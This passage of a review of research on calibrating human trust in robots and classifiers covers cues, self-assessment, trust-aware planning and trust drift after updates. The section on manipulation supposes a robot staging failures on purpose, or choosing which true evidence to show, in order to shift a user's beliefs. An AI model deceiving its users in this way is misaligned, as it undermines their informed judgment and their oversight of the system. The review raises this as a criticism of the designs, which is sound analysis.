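The 88 people who received cues had the same reliability indicator as the 28 who didn't. Their cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The message worked best. People who received it inspected 17% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 63% in the storm, while those who received the other cues inspected 37% to 42% by hand in the storm. The message group also became significantly better than the uncued group at telling potholes from sound road. They judged 72% of the checkpoints correctly in the storm, compared with 60%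 for the uncued group, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Okamura and Yamada's *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* reports that a simple cue helped with both undertrust and overtrust in a smaller experiment with 70 people.

The changes in behaviour are clear, but they may not reflect changes in trust. Someone who reads that her choice might not be a good idea can obey the message, as she obeyed the drone before. Only 7% of the people in that group triggered the message at the last checkpoint analysed, down from 38% at the one before, so some may have changed their habits. Withdrawing the cues and watching what people did next would be a better test. The sample is also unusual, since 78 of the original 194 participants dropped out of the analysis after steering the drone off course and running out of time.

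The larger difficulty is that the experimenters set $p_R$, whereas a real arm has to estimate it. Suppose the arm wrongly estimates that it sorts 99% of clear plastic parts correctly, and the technician sensibly sorts them herself with 98% accuracy. The system will classify her as undertrusting and prompt her to hand over the plastic.

### Joining the robot's confidence to a prediction of trust

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested a system that estimates how likely it is to be right, predicts how much its human partner trusts it, and uses both to decide whether to ask for help. Participants labelled 50 images of animals and vehicles with a classifier that was 80% accurate. For each image, the classifier either requested help or declined it, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

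The participants were sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked. Each worked with two versions of the classifier. In one, the confidence score was the probability the classifier assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. In the other, the score came from a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

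In the first round, with eight people, the better self-assessment cut needless takeovers from an average of 9.4 to 4.1 per session and uncorrected machine errors from 4.8 to 2.4. Team accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. Reported trust was 34% higher, although the two classifiers were equally accurate. This is good evidence that accurate confidence improves reliance, though it comes from a very small group of experienced people. Both versions ran inside the loop, so the experiment doesn't show that the loop itself helps. Predicted trust was first used in the second round, which had similar results with another eight people.

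The first round's rule for requesting help could also reduce warnings to people who rely on the classifier too much. The classifier requested help when its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50% and dropped by five points each time its partner ignored a request. Suppose a busy technician ignores four requests from an arm that follows this rule. The threshold falls to 30%, so the arm stops requesting help with a clear clamp it is only 40% sure of, even though ignoring the requests showed that she relies on it too much. The second round replaced the threshold with a network that predicted whether the person would help, so that the classifier would request help when it needed it and was likely to get it. That could also reduce warnings to someone who rarely helps.

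### Planning with a model of the partner's beliefs

A robot can also choose its physical actions to influence what its partner believes. In a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues, which Warmsley and colleagues summarize, a robot clearing a table inferred how much its partner trusted it and planned its actions to maximize team performance. It learned to pick up low-risk objects while trust was low and move on to high-risk ones once trust had grown.

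Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, gave their robot a different incentive. (This is Joshua Lee of the National University of Singapore.) They model a person's belief about the robot's capability as a count of the successes and failures she has seen for each action. If she has seen 19 successes and 1 failure, she expects success 95% of the time. At each step the robot earns a bonus for how far her belief overlaps with the truth:

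$$\min(t, c) + \min(1-t,\, 1-c) = 1 - |t - c|$$

where $t$ is the success rate she expects and $c$ is the true one. If the arm's true rate on plastic is 70%, it earns 0.75 when she expects 95%, 1 when she expects 70%, and 0.75 again when she expects 45%. It gains nothing by making her trust it more than it deserves.

They tested this with a real robot that helped people collect items on a shopping list. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, the person couldn't take bottles of corrosive cleaner, and neither knew the other's limits at first. Only the person knew the list. The robot could hover over the sweets to show that it couldn't lift them, and people could make a similar gesture about the bottles. Fourteen people worked with this robot for five rounds and fourteen with one that inferred the shopping list but modelled neither partner's capabilities.

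Teams with the new robot scored significantly higher over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). Participants reported more trust in it at the end (p = 0.037), though this difference would not be significant after correcting for the four questions compared. Unusually, the researchers asked participants after each round whether the robot was better or worse than they were at picking up each kind of item, and the answers became more accurate.

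In that last experiment, the researchers excluded four of the 28 participants for saying in the final round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the bottle, which the participants couldn't pick up at all. This may have been a sensible check for inattention, but it also removed people whose beliefs about capability were plainly wrong. Because the comparison robot lacked both the capability models and the bonus, the experiment also can't show that the bonus was what helped.

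### When steering trust becomes manipulation

A robot that plans its actions around a user's beliefs acts to change those beliefs, usually without telling the user. The company that built the robot may profit when the user uses it more. Critics can reasonably ask how this differs from manipulation.

Designers mostly reply that their target is accurate trust. Warmsley and colleagues write that they do not aim merely to inflate trust, because that could lead to over-reliance, and they call the increase they observed a by-product of calibration. Okamura and Yamada's cues work against both overtrust and undertrust. Lee and colleagues' bonus falls whenever belief is above or below actual capability. Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to maximize a robot's trustworthiness and to make people's expectations fit its demonstrated capabilities and limits. On this view, influence is legitimate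 if it moves people towards the truth and would lower their trust as readily as raise it.

This condition rules out the crudest abuse, a robot that seeks trust as an end in itself. It also distinguishes this approach from planning for team performance alone, which might lead a robot to overstate its abilities to a hesitant partner if that improved the team's score.

But a robot can make a person's trust accurate by deceiving them. In Lee and colleagues' model, the robot may fail on purpose to show what it can't do. If the technician expected the arm to succeed 95% of the time on plastic, it could deliberately drop parts until her estimate fell to the correct 70%. The arm would earn its full bonus, but it would have deceived her. Hovering over sweets it really couldn't lift, by contrast, was honest. The researchers note that in practice a robot might signal that it can't do a task instead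 of actually failing at it, but the bonus doesn't distinguish a staged failure from a real one.

The case is subtler when a robot selects which true evidence to show. The table-clearing robot did move the low-risk objects safely, but whether its partner was right to trust it with a glass afterwards depends on whether it could handle glasses. This approach would be easier to defend if the robot also showed her what it was likely to drop.

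Someone also has to decide how much trust is right. *Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of trust in healthcare AI, observes that talk of overtrust and undertrust implies a universal standard for how much trust people should place in a system. A person's estimate of how often a robot succeeds can be compared with its actual success rate. But the right amount of checking also depends on how serious an error would be, so a manager in a hurry and a careful technician could program different cues from the same success rate. If the system follows the manager's preference and prompts the technician to check less, she should be told.

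### How trust and capability drift apart

All these experiments were short, whereas a hospital might keep a robot arm for years and update it many times. Participants took 34 minutes on average in Ventura and colleagues' study and about an hour in Lee and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues designed their study to last 90 minutes.

*Multi-device trust transfer* (2022) argues that successes raise trust and failures lower it, so repeating a task should bring trust into line with capability. Lee and colleagues' results over five rounds fit this prediction, but Ventura and colleagues' results over 15 cases don't. This is probably because repetition can only calibrate trust when people see the results. The shoppers in Lee and colleagues' study saw whether each attempt worked, whereas the people judging skin lesions in Ventura and colleagues' study never found out.

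An update can undo that progress. Suppose the technician has watched the arm place 950 of 1,000 metal items correctly, and a new version then succeeds only 75% of the time. If she weighs all her experience equally, as Lee and colleagues' model of a partner assumes, her estimate after $n$ more items is

$$\frac{950 + 0.75\,n}{1000 + n}$$

It takes 333 items to fall to 90%, the point at which she should start checking metal. By then the arm has misplaced about 83 of them. If she looks at only one item in twenty, the fall takes about 6,700 items. Real people may give recent failures more weight than this, but they can only do so for failures they see.

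Long uneventful use makes this worse, because people check a robot less when it has a good record. Okamura and Yamada point out that people recalibrate their trust only in response to new evidence, and they may get none until they change what they do. In their experiment, participants kept relying on the system in a storm after six checkpoints of good weather. For the same reason, the technician may keep sorting plastic herself after an update has taught the arm to handle it.

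People may be especially likely to miss a gradual decline in a robot's reliability. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a 2024 review, treats calibration as the accuracy, at one moment, of a judgment that changes over time. It lists findings that people quickly trust automation too much, and that they are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. If a robot's lens gets slightly dirtier each week, its reliability might never change enough at once for people to notice.

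Most of the evidence on how the timing of a robot's failures affects trust comes from single sessions. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which an early drop in reliability reduced trust more than a later one. Pagliarani and colleagues cite other experiments in which a run of errors mattered particularly near the end of an interaction. Neither finding shows how a technician's trust changes over months of routine work.

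Structured first sessions are meant to give people an accurate picture of the machine before habits form. Warmsley and colleagues recommend that people and machines train together before and after each task, so that people keep adjusting what they expect of the machine's ability and of its self-assessment. In her first session, the technician could predict what the arm will do with each staged item and then watch it try.

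Ventura and colleagues' introductions resembled a first session, and they had little effect. But their participants only looked at examples, whereas she would make predictions and see where she was wrong. The order of the items could also matter. If the arm dropped three clamps at the start, she might distrust it with forceps for weeks, so it would make sense to mix plastic and metal items from the beginning.

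She would need another session after each update, though it could cover only the items on which the old and new versions disagree. The engineers would also have to tell her that they had changed the arm.
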